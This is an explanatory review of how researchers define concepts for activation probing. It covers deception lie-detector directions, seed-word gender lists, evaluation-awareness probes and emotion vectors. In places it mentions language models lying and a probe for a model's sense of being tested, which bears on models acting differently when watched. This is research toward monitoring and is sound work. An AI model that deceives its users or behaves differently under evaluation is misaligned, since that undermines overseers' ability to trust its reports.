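# Defining concepts for probing: word lists, contrastive examples, labelled data and behaviour

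## What a concept direction is and four ways to define the concept

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. One of its main tools for language models is the concept direction. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and many properties of the text, such as its sentiment, correspond fairly well to directions in the space of those numbers. A researcher who has the direction for a concept can use it to measure how strongly the concept is present, or to push the model toward the concept while it runs. A dependable direction for deception would help with safety by working as a lie detector on a system whose statements nobody could otherwise check.

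The numbers have no labels, however, so researchers have to find the direction for deception using examples, some with the concept and some without. The rule for deciding which examples have the concept is called its operationalization. Researchers have used lists of words, pairs of contrasting prompts, collections of labelled texts, and records of what a model did. They often give the resulting directions the same name, although it is far from clear that the directions represent the same concept.

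### From text to a direction

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called an activation, which is hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Researchers mostly read activations from the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. A text of fifty tokens has fifty activations at every layer, so the researcher must choose which to use. The usual choices are the activation of the last token, which can contain information from all the tokens before it, and the average over all tokens.

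Take a pile of texts with the concept (the positives) and a pile without it (the negatives), and record one activation from each. An estimator is a procedure that turns these labelled activations into a single direction. The simplest one is the difference of means:

*w* = (average activation of the positives) − (average activation of the negatives)

The main alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe, typically logistic regression, learns one weight for each number in the activation, and these weights also form a direction. Both methods score a new text with the dot product *w*·*h*, which multiplies each number in the activation *h* by the matching number in the direction *w* and adds up the results. The difference of means doesn't account for how widely the activations scatter within each pile, while a logistic probe can,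 so the two methods can give different directions from the same labels. The dataset need not be large. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, used 144 training examples per concept, and the difference of means was among the best methods at detecting concepts in new text.

### How researchers judge a direction

The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the direction points the wrong way. Researchers compute it on examples held out of training, but these usually come from the same source as the training data. A harder test is transfer, where a probe trained on one dataset or definition has to work on another.

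Cosine similarity compares two directions without using any examples. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.4 indicates meaningful similarity even though the directions are still 66 degrees apart.

Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. A direction can detect a concept well but steer less well. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between the difference of means and a version corrected for scatter, and compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference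 of means than the best direction for detection.

### Four ways to define deception

Suppose that somebody wants a direction for deception. The four kinds of operationalization would supply these examples:

| Route | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | *lie*, *cheat* | *honest*, *sincere* |
| Contrast pair | A question after an instruction to deceive | The same question after an instruction to be honest |
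| Labelled dataset | False statements | True statements |
| Behavioural definition | Replies in which the model lied | Replies in which the model answered honestly |

The four definitions capture different things. The words in such a list, called seed words, are vocabulary for talking about deception, and using them is not itself deceptive. The contrast pair captures a model that has been given an instruction, often before it has generated any text. False statements are not always lies, since an honest but misinformed person can make them too. Only the behavioural definition contains acts of deception by the model, and it uses text that the model generated itself (on-policy text). It also takes the most work, because someone must first catch the model lying and show that it was a lie.

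### Why everything that differs gets in

A little algebra shows why the choice matters. Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, each with its own fixed vector:

*h*(*x*) = Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*) *u*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the vector for feature *k*, and *f*ₖ(*x*) is how strongly text *x* has that feature. This is an idealization, but much of the field works with it. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average activation of the positives is Σₖ (mean *f*ₖ in positives) *u*ₖ, and likewise for the negatives. Subtract one from the other:

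*w* = Σₖ (mean *f*ₖ in positives − mean *f*ₖ in negatives) *u*ₖ

Every property of the texts, not only deception, enters the direction with a weight equal to the difference between its average in the positive texts and its average in the negative texts. Only properties that are equally common in both sets cancel out.

Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Deception is present in all the deceptive texts and none of the honest ones, so its weight is 1. If 70% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the honest ones contain a negation, negation has weight 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If every deceptive text comes after an instruction to play a con artist, and no honest text does, the con-artist feature also has weight 1, and more data of the same kind won't separate it from deception. A property that differs between the classes along with the concept is called a confound.

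Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, make the same point in words, that the difference of means keeps everything that systematically separates the classes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as possible confounds, and warns that hidden imbalances can survive deliberate balancing. Small datasets also add confounds by chance. With 72 texts in each class, the frequency of a property that half of all texts have will typically differ between the classes by about 8 percentage points.

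A simulation in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) supports the formula. Klein generated artificial activations from a target feature, a confound and noise, with the target and the confound agreeing in 90% of the training examples. The confound was then present in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so flipping it alone should move the score by 0.8 of the distance between the classes. The measured figure was about 0.75 for both logistic regression and the difference of means. When the two features agreed only half the time, as they would by chance, the effect was roughly zero.

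Even when the training data is balanced, other features can still affect the score. The score of a new text is *w*·*h* = Σₖ *f*ₖ (*w*·*u*ₖ), so a feature contributes to it whenever the feature's vector is not orthogonal to *w*. Klein found such overlap in real activations from restaurant reviews, where the directions for good service and good food had cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.83. Choosing better examples will not separate these directions, because they are close together in the model itself.

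### What each route tends to let in

Directions built from word lists pick up valence, the difference between good and bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly inside Llama models. They took ten antonym pairs per axis, averaged each word's activations over four short prompts (a request to define the word, for instance), and then averaged the ten differences. The positions of 360 words along these axes correlate with human ratings, at above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. But the axes overlap heavily. Three underlying dimensions account for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, where perpendicular axes would give about 9%, and the leading dimension is close to good against bad. Steering a word along one axis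 also shifted the model's ratings on the others, in line with the cosine similarity between the axes. *Lie* and *cheat* are bad and *honest* and *sincere* are good, so a direction built from them will contain a good deal of valence. This list is also flawed because its positive examples are verbs and its negative examples are adjectives.

Contrast pairs are much better at removing the subject matter, because both sides contain the same question, which cancels out. The difference between the instructions remains, including their exact wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters for a related concept, a model's sense that it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then computed a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs, using the same task texts throughout.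 Two directions from the same pair, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had 0.37. Only 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all framings. Across four models of increasing size, changing only the "ordinary use" framing moved the correlation between model size and probe score from +0.94 to −0.82, enough to reverse a scientific conclusion. More wordings would have helped, but more tasks would not, since the direction for any one wording had already settled almost completely.

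The positive and negative texts in a labelled dataset may differ in more than the concept because of how they were produced. False statements may contain more negations than true ones, concern more obscure subjects, or just sound odd. Wu and colleagues guard against one such problem by testing on hard negatives, texts that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For deception, a hard negative could be a sentence about somebody lying on a beach. Another remedy is to make the positive and negative examples as alike as possible, but the evidence for this is less encouraging than one might expect. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a direction that separates correct computer programs from incorrect ones. Their original pairs set a reference solution against a model's failed attempt, which could also differ from it in algorithm, style and variable names, so they built new pairs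 that differed only in a small planted bug. On one of their two benchmarks, the direction found from the new pairs separated such pairs with high accuracy but did not carry over to ranking ordinary attempts at the same tasks. Perhaps planted bugs are too narrow a sample of the ways in which programs go wrong. Tiny edits that turn true statements false could have the same weakness as a sample of lies.

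A concept defined by a model's behaviour includes whatever caused that behaviour. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the positive examples are a model's successes and the negative examples its failures on a task with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". If the failures cluster on items with one of those answers, the difference between success and failure is largely the difference between the two answers, and a direction meant to represent reasoning ability pushes the model toward one of them. Estimating the direction with principal component analysis instead did not fix the problem. Similarly, if a model lies mostly by answering "no", or mostly about one topic, the direction meant to represent lying will instead represent "no" or that topic.

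A further difficulty with the behavioural route is that a wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model had the right one. For a related problem, Sadeghi and Becker ask each factual question six times and check whether any of the answers is correct. They note that this shows whether a correct answer is reachable under their sampling, not what the model knows.

### Building a labelled dataset with care

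In *What are They Thinking?*, a University of Toronto project, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out to carefully label examples of four abstract concepts: ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They started with a written definition of each, such as ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage. To arrive at these definitions, they labelled trial examples independently, noted which unwritten criteria they were using, and revised the text over two or three rounds.

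For templates, the team drew 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, without regard to any of the four concepts. Two separately prompted copies of GPT-4o then wrote new texts imitating each passage's structure, one with the concept and one without it. In one pair for ambition, the first speaker aims to reach a million followers within the year, and the second needs the followers to see something. The setting changed every five examples, for instance from sports to politics to music. For the texts without the concept, the team told GPT-4o to write something irrelevant to the concept and not its opposite, so the ambition direction contrasts ambition with everything else. A dataset that contrasted ambition with laziness would have defined ambition differently.

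A generator does not always follow its instructions, so the team used a separate prompted classifier to relabel every text. They refined its prompt until the classifier agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples per concept. Four people labelled the examples for ambition and envy, with substantial agreement, and one person labelled those for democracy and investigation. The team kept a pair only if the classifier gave its two texts opposite labels. They also searched for stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" to remove any pair that named the concept outright. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each concept.

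This is about as careful as current practice gets, but word choice still reveals a lot about whether the concept is present. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy on the averaged vectors of layer 0, before the model had done any processing. Each token's vector there depends on that token alone, so the average is little more than a record of which words occur. Some reliance on vocabulary is reasonable, since ambitious people do talk about aims and milestones, and vocabulary may be part of the concept. The team also ran its probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences showed the concept. The probe's output at the latest word rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards. The output of a probe that only tracked ambitious vocabulary would have risen there too.

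### Decodable, used, and valid

A high score can suggest three conclusions, each of which needs separate evidence. One is that the concept is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information. Even this needs checking, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorizing the labels. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task selectivity. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects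 that predicting fixed random labels is a rather trivial task, which a pure memorizer solves best and which looks little like language.

High selectivity does not show that the activations encode the target property, although a 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, takes it to. Random labels have no link to the concept or to any confound in the text, so a probe that detects only negations can still have high selectivity. The Toronto control is even weaker. Abdelwahab and colleagues randomized the labels or the inputs in training and then tested on the real examples, where accuracy fell to about 50%. Training on meaningless labels should give 50% on a balanced test regardless of the probe's capacity or the dataset's flaws.

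A probe may read information that the model does not use. The standard test is to remove the direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports this test in three models, each with a direction that predicts when the model will flip its answer. Two of the directions predicted flips better than chance, with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710, but removing them changed nothing. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, cut flips by 4.8 percentage points. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a Gemma model's activations showed whether an earlier gain or loss had been realized, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risk-taking. Even when a probe's direction as a whole affects the output, the output may not depend on most of the features that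 the probe weights heavily. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this for a true/false probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

Construct validity is a term from psychological testing for whether a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Klein proves that AUROC cannot establish construct validity. Let *T* be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *N* be the same for a confound. The score *T* + 0.5*N* is at least 1 for every positive and at most 0.5 for every negative, so it ranks all positives above all negatives, just as the score *T* does. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though *T* + 0.5*N* changes when the confound changes and the concept does not.

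The gap is large in practice. Klein trained probes for service quality on restaurant reviews in which the verdicts on service and food agreed 90% of the time, then rewrote only the comments about food. These edits shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe, among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent in AUROC. Picking the probe that did best on reviews where food and service disagree reduced the average shift from 69% to 54% and lowered AUROC by only about 0.01.

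In a second experiment, the problem came from the training data. Amazon reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but they use more negations in negative ones. When Klein resampled the reviews so that either property matched the sentiment 90% of the time, the sentiment probes relied on self-reference at least as much as on negation. They had learned a correlation between self-reference and sentiment that hardly exists outside the sample.

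These checks cover only the confounds that somebody has thought of, and they don't test whether the labels match the intended concept. A dataset of true and false statements could pass all of them, and its direction would still represent falsehood rather than lying, because honest people who are misinformed also make false statements.

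## Gender defined by lists of words

Social scientists have long used lists of words to stand for concepts. In the 2010s, researchers began to turn such lists into directions in static word embeddings, which were then the usual way for programs to represent word meanings. A static embedding gives each word one vector, often of 100 to 300 numbers, that is the same in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Words are the only things in such a model that can be labelled, so anyone who wants its gender direction has to choose words that stand for gender.

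Differences between the vectors also have meaning. For example, *man* minus *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found that it is also close to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker* in a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. They wanted to measure and remove such stereotypes, which required a direction for gender.

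### The principal component of paired differences

One pair of words gives only a rough direction. *Man* can also mean people in general, or serve as an exclamation or a verb (*man the station*), and *woman* has no matching uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, among them *she–he*, *daughter–son* and *Mary–John*. For each pair they found the midpoint of the two vectors and subtracted it from both, which leaves two opposite vectors, each half the difference between the words. They then took the first principal component of all these vectors, the direction along which they vary most. If *d*ᵢ is the difference vector of pair *i*, this is the unit vector *g* that maximizes

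Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ·*g*)²

A single direction explained most of the variance among the ten pairs. Ten random vectors have no such dominant direction.

To check the pairs, the team asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Using *she–he*, they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words correctly, and no pair scored below 75% on either. Nearly all the seed words are gendered by definition, yet they predict stereotypes almost as well as definitions. This suited a study of bias, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted a direction for grammatical or biological gender alone.

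### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures people's associations by their response times. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists: target words *X* and *Y*, such as mathematics and arts words, and attribute words *A* and *B*, such as male and female words. The association of a word *w* with the attributes is

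*s*(*w*) = (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A*) − (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*)

and the effect size is

(mean *s* over *X* − mean *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all target words)

Here is a small example with invented cosines, where *A* contains only *he* and *B* only *she*:

| Target word | Cosine with *he* | Cosine with *she* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *math* | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
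| *algebra* | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| *poetry* | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| *dance* | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The mathematics words average +0.075 and the arts words −0.075, a gap of 0.15. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.079, gives an effect size of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If every association were a tenth as strong, the effect size would still be 1.9. A large effect size therefore means that the two target lists separate cleanly, even if the associations are tiny. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) divides by the sample standard deviation instead, which would give 1.64 for the same numbers.

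To assess significance, the test regroups the target words into two new sets of equal size in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than the original. In GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Using a variant of the test for single words, they also found that the association of 50 occupations with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women.

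The test also implicitly defines a direction. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, so *s*(*w*) is the dot product of *w* with the difference of means, which is the average of *A* minus the average of *B*. A researcher can therefore use either the test or the principal component to estimate a direction from the same lists.

### 178 lists from 18 papers

Later researchers copied both the methods and the word lists. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where they came from. Seven papers reused earlier lists, seven extracted words from a corpus, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five used words the researchers had picked by hand. A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or population records such as the US census. Some papers used several sources, and many did not explain their choice.

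To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained their own embeddings on four small collections of the sort a social scientist might study: *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, Wikipedia articles, Goodreads reviews of romance books, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. For each collection, they trained word2vec on 20 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the documents) to separate the effect of the word list from the effect of which documents happened to be included.

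Antoniak and Mimno considered a scholar who wants to know whether reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published "female" lists and measured the cosine similarity of each to an average of unpleasant words. The six lists roughly agreed in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so whether the two genres look alike or quite different depends on the list. The lists varied similarly in the much larger Google News embedding, so the small size of the review collections can't be the whole explanation.

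Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the lists don't define the same thing. One contains *woman*, *she* and *girl*. Another has *nun*, *coquette*, *witch* and *businesswoman*. A third consists entirely of jobs that people associate with women, such as *nanny* and *receptionist*. The words *nun* and *witch* presumably appear near different words in history books than in romances. All six lists carry the label "female", so a reader who sees only the label would not know which concept the scholar had measured.

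### Coherence and the surname lists

Antoniak and Mimno also proposed a score for how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. They rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the direction and take the average rank of each list. Coherence is the absolute difference between the two averages, normalized to run from 0 to 1. These are some of their scores for published lists, using the difference of means on the Wikipedia embeddings:

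| Lists | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Career words and family words | 0.933 |
| Female and male words (*sister*, *she*; *brother*, *he*) | 0.909 |
| Female and male words (*countrywoman*, *sororal*; *countryman*, *fraternal*) | 0.375 |
| Asian surnames and Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black surnames and White surnames | 0.050 |

The bottom row has a simple explanation. Each surname list has 20 names, and 19 of them are on both lists. The only difference is that the Black list has *howard* where the White list has *nelson*. When one average is subtracted from the other, the shared names cancel, and what remains is

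*w* = (*howard* − *nelson*) / 20

A direction that is supposed to represent race is just the difference between two surnames, *howard* and *nelson*. The shared names also cancel when the ranks are compared. Even if *howard* ranked first in the whole vocabulary and *nelson* last, the average ranks would differ by only a twentieth of the vocabulary, so these lists could score at most 0.050, assuming that the normalization divides by vocabulary size. The lists overlap because available US census data do not distinguish some racial groups by surname.

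Low coherence is a useful warning, but high coherence is weak evidence that a list is good. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial lists, each from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. A list of distance words (*mile*, *yards*) paired with a list of words around *example* and *instance* scored 1.000 after rounding. Any two lists about different subjects will score highly. The score is also calculated on the same words that produced the direction. The two pairs of female and male lists are more informative because both define gender, yet they score 0.909 and 0.375. The lower-scoring lists are much longer and include many unusual words, which may explain the difference.

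### What the pairing does

Shuffling the pairs keeps every seed word but matches it with a different partner, say *woman* with *his*. This cannot change the difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the average of one list minus the average of the other, however the words are matched. The principal component can change, because it depends on the square of each difference. Subtracting *man* from *woman* cancels most of what the two words share, but subtracting *his* from *woman* leaves the difference between a noun and a pronoun, which could account for more of the variance than gender does.

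Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant component in the *New York Times* embeddings when they used the original gender pairs, but not when they shuffled which words were paired. With the original pairs, *herself*, *ms* and *her* were at one end of the direction and *himself* and *his* at the other. After shuffling, *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* were all at the same end, so the direction had more to do with family than with gender. The male end of the original direction also included *pitching*, *baseball* and *syndergaard*, the surname of a baseball pitcher. None of the seed words concerns sport, but the articles are from the baseball season, and the men in them were often baseball players.

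Shuffling had the opposite effect for social class. The first component explained more variance for shuffled pairs of rich and poor words than for sensible pairs such as *richest–poorest*. A dominant component shows that the pairs differ in some common way, which in mismatched pairs such as *luxury–poorest* could be partly grammatical. Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of names, which have no natural pairing.

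### The reproduction

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the whole study at the University of Amsterdam without the original code, which was not public, and confirmed most of its results. The "female" lists again gave different results for unpleasantness. On the shuffled gender direction, *she* and *his* ranked next to each other at the top. Career and family were again the most coherent published lists, at 0.999 on the *New York Times* embeddings, and the Black and White surname lists were again among the least coherent.

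Antoniak and Mimno reported that the first principal component explains less variance when two lists are more similar, with a correlation of −0.67 for artificial lists in the Wikipedia embeddings. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but in the two Goodreads collections the correlation was near zero or slightly positive. Coherence fell with similarity in all four collections. Van der Togt and colleagues also could not match the original vocabulary sizes. They counted 228,318 distinct words for Wikipedia, compared with 546,828 in the original study, though their count is closer to the official figure. The general warning about seed words holds up well, but the relationship between similarity and explained variance depends on the corpus.

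### How a list goes wrong

Some failures come from the words themselves. A static embedding gives each word one vector for all its senses, so the verb in *to grandfather a regulation* affects any direction computed from *grandfather*. Some lists also contain the stereotype they are used to measure. Antoniak and Mimno found *mom* and *mum* in a list for domestic work, and *fat* and *wrinkled* in a list for ugliness. Using the domestic-work list to test whether a corpus links women with housework partly assumes the result, because *mom* and *mum* already refer to women. The standard list of unpleasant words includes *divorce*, *poverty* and *cancer*, which a corpus may mention more often with some groups for reasons other than dislike.

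The effect of word frequency is harder to notice. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and the cosine divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both a male and a female word, whose lengths are 4 and 5. The cosines are 2/(2×4) = 0.25 and 2/(2×5) = 0.20, so the neutral word seems to lean male. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove for single attribute words that the association test treats a neutral word as neutral only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. *Man* and *woman* are close enough in frequency in most text collections, but names often are not. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) describes a false finding caused by such a difference. Bias scores from regional text appeared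 to track racial hostility in surveys and experiments, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for how common the minority group's names were relative to the majority's.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also show how easily a researcher can get a desired result by choosing the word list. *Door* scores as more male than *curtain* if the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female if they are *man* and *woman*. They exaggerate the problem by calling both results highly significant. With one word in each target list, there are only two ways to group the words, so the effect size is always 2 or −2 and the p-value is always 0 or 0.5. The reversal is real, but it doesn't show that results from lists of eight words would reverse as easily.

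The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, removing the directions of a set of word pairs makes the remaining words neutral with respect to those pairs. The guarantee covers only the pairs in the set, however well chosen, so removing the *man–woman* direction does not guarantee neutrality with respect to *policeman–policewoman*.

### What lists do well

A word list takes almost no effort to make, and anyone can read it. A reader who sees the surname lists side by side can find the flaw in a minute, but a similar flaw in thousands of generated stories could go unnoticed for years. Researchers can also easily compare different corpora, decades or models by applying the same words to each.

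Word lists can also give stable results for gender. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) retrained embeddings from different random starting points and ran the association test on each. The gender associations were strong and consistent, but the statistical significance of the race associations often depended on the starting point.

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) is the strongest defence of lists. It compares several bias measures, all using the same word lists, on 104 occupations in embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century and in a contemporary embedding. Measures that average the word vectors tracked the actual share of women in each occupation. Measures that use a principal component, including those of Bolukbasi and of Ethayarajh, often did not. Bommasani and Liang's own averaging measure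 was also quite stable when they varied the word lists. They have an interest in its success, and they say that its reliability for rare words and under larger changes to the lists is still poorly understood. But the results fit the algebra of shuffled pairs, and they suggest that some of the instability blamed on seed words comes from the estimator. Averaging seems the safer default for lists this short.

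### From word vectors to language models

Language models still contain static embeddings in their input layer. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that directions from antonym pairs such as *kind–cruel* in these input vectors correlate highly with human ratings. Word vectors are also a baseline for claims about what the deeper layers add.

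In the deeper layers a word has a different vector in every sentence, which reduces the problem of words with several senses but makes the choice of sentences part of the definition. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) deals with this by pairing each sentence with a copy in which the gendered word is replaced by its counterpart. It uses nine of Bolukbasi's ten pairs, leaving out *Mary–John*, and 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word. Averaged over the matching sentences, the pairs still gave a usable gender direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and random pairs again showed no such dominant component. Kozlowski and Boutyline, whose semantic axes also come from antonym pairs, got similar results with all four of their prompts. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the surrounding text, but it doesn't test the choice of antonyms.

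Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification of Contextualized Word Representations*, varied the words in two early contextual models, ELMo and BERT. The vectors for *man* and *woman* separated cleanly along their first principal component. Adding *boy* and *girl* made the first component separate adults from children, and adding *Mary* and *John* made it separate names from other words. *Male* and *female* made a poor pair in ELMo, perhaps because writers mostly use them for animals or for exceptions such as *male model*. However, Sedoc and Ungar pooled all the vectors, whereas Bolukbasi's procedure subtracts each pair's midpoint. Subtracting it would have removed most of the difference between adults and children, because the two words in each pair match in age, so their result shows a problem with unpaired lists more than with Bolukbasi's procedure.

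Seed words chosen to capture one kind of gender can also carry another. In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects, and some of these nouns also have masculine or feminine associations. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) measures these associations by each noun's cosine similarity to a separate semantic gender axis, and weights the nouns accordingly before computing a grammatical gender direction.

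Some of these problems will carry over to language models because they come from arithmetic or word choice. Shared words cancel in any difference of means, and a list containing *mom* confounds housework with gender in any model. The frequency proof relies on how word2vec and GloVe learn their vectors, so it does not cover activations in the residual stream. Antoniak and Mimno expected their findings to extend to contextual models, but both they and the Amsterdam team tested only static embeddings. Neither study can show how much the six "female" lists would disagree inside a current language model.

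## Emotions defined by a word, a story or a labelled example

A single pair of words can give a usable direction in a language model. In 2023, researchers tested this in Llama-2-7b-chat with the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios labelled for which one is more pleasant. In one pair, somebody forgets to wear a virus-proof mask when visiting a nursing home or a pet store, and the pet store scenario is labelled more pleasant. The researchers put each scenario into a prompt about the amount of happiness in it and recorded the activations. To get the word-pair direction, they put *Love* and *Hate* into the same prompt and subtracted one activation from the other. The methods they compared it with used about 6,850 pairs of scenarios.

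*Love* minus *Hate* picked the more pleasant scenario in about 78% of test pairs, compared with about 83% for logistic regression, the best method. Random directions got about 60%, partly because the researchers flipped every direction to point toward the pleasant side. The word pair also steered the model quite well when it had to finish half-written scenarios, while logistic regression steered worse than the other methods in the later layers. After the researchers removed *Love* minus *Hate* from the activations, a new classifier could still detect pleasantness as easily as before, whereas removing the difference of means made this much harder. The word pair's direction was therefore correlated with pleasantness but captured little of it, and part of its success came from the prompt, which mentions happiness.

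This task only required telling good from bad. Telling desperation from fear or guilt is harder. The largest attempt to do so uses words only to name the emotions and uses stories as the data.

### From 171 words to 171 vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for emotions in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as *happy*, *calm* and *desperate*, Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics per word, a total of 205,200. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. This ban addresses a worry about previous research that Keeman (2026) had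 raised a few weeks earlier in *Whether, Not Which*. If the texts name the emotion, a supposed emotion circuit may only detect a word such as *devastated*.

The team then turned the stories into vectors. At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, they averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average over all the emotions. Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explain half of the variance there, and removed those components from every emotion vector. In symbols,

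*v*ₑ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)(*μ*ₑ − *μ̄*)

where *μ*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, *μ̄* is the average over all emotions, and the columns of *U* are the neutral components. Multiplying by *I* − *UU*ᵀ removes whatever lies along those components.

Before the last step, this is a difference of means with the other 170 emotions as the negative examples. (Subtracting the average of all 171 emotions instead of the other 170 changes only the length of the vector.) Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes the effect of topic. It also removes anything that all the stories share, such as Claude's way of writing fiction, but not circumstances that usually come with one emotion. The vector for *desperate* makes the model more likely to produce *urgent* and *bankrupt* as well as *desperate*, presumably because desperate characters are often short of time or money. The choice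 of emotions also affects every vector, because it changes the average. With twenty more words for fear, the average would shift towards fear, and the vector for *calm* would point further away from it.

### Steering toward bliss and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had the model choose between each pair, in both orders, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as chess players are rated from their wins and losses. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the *blissful* vector on its tokens, and at −0.74 with that of the *hostile* vector. The main evidence that these vectors matter, though, comes from steering.

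They then added an emotion vector to the tokens of half the activities and repeated the choices. The *blissful* vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering.

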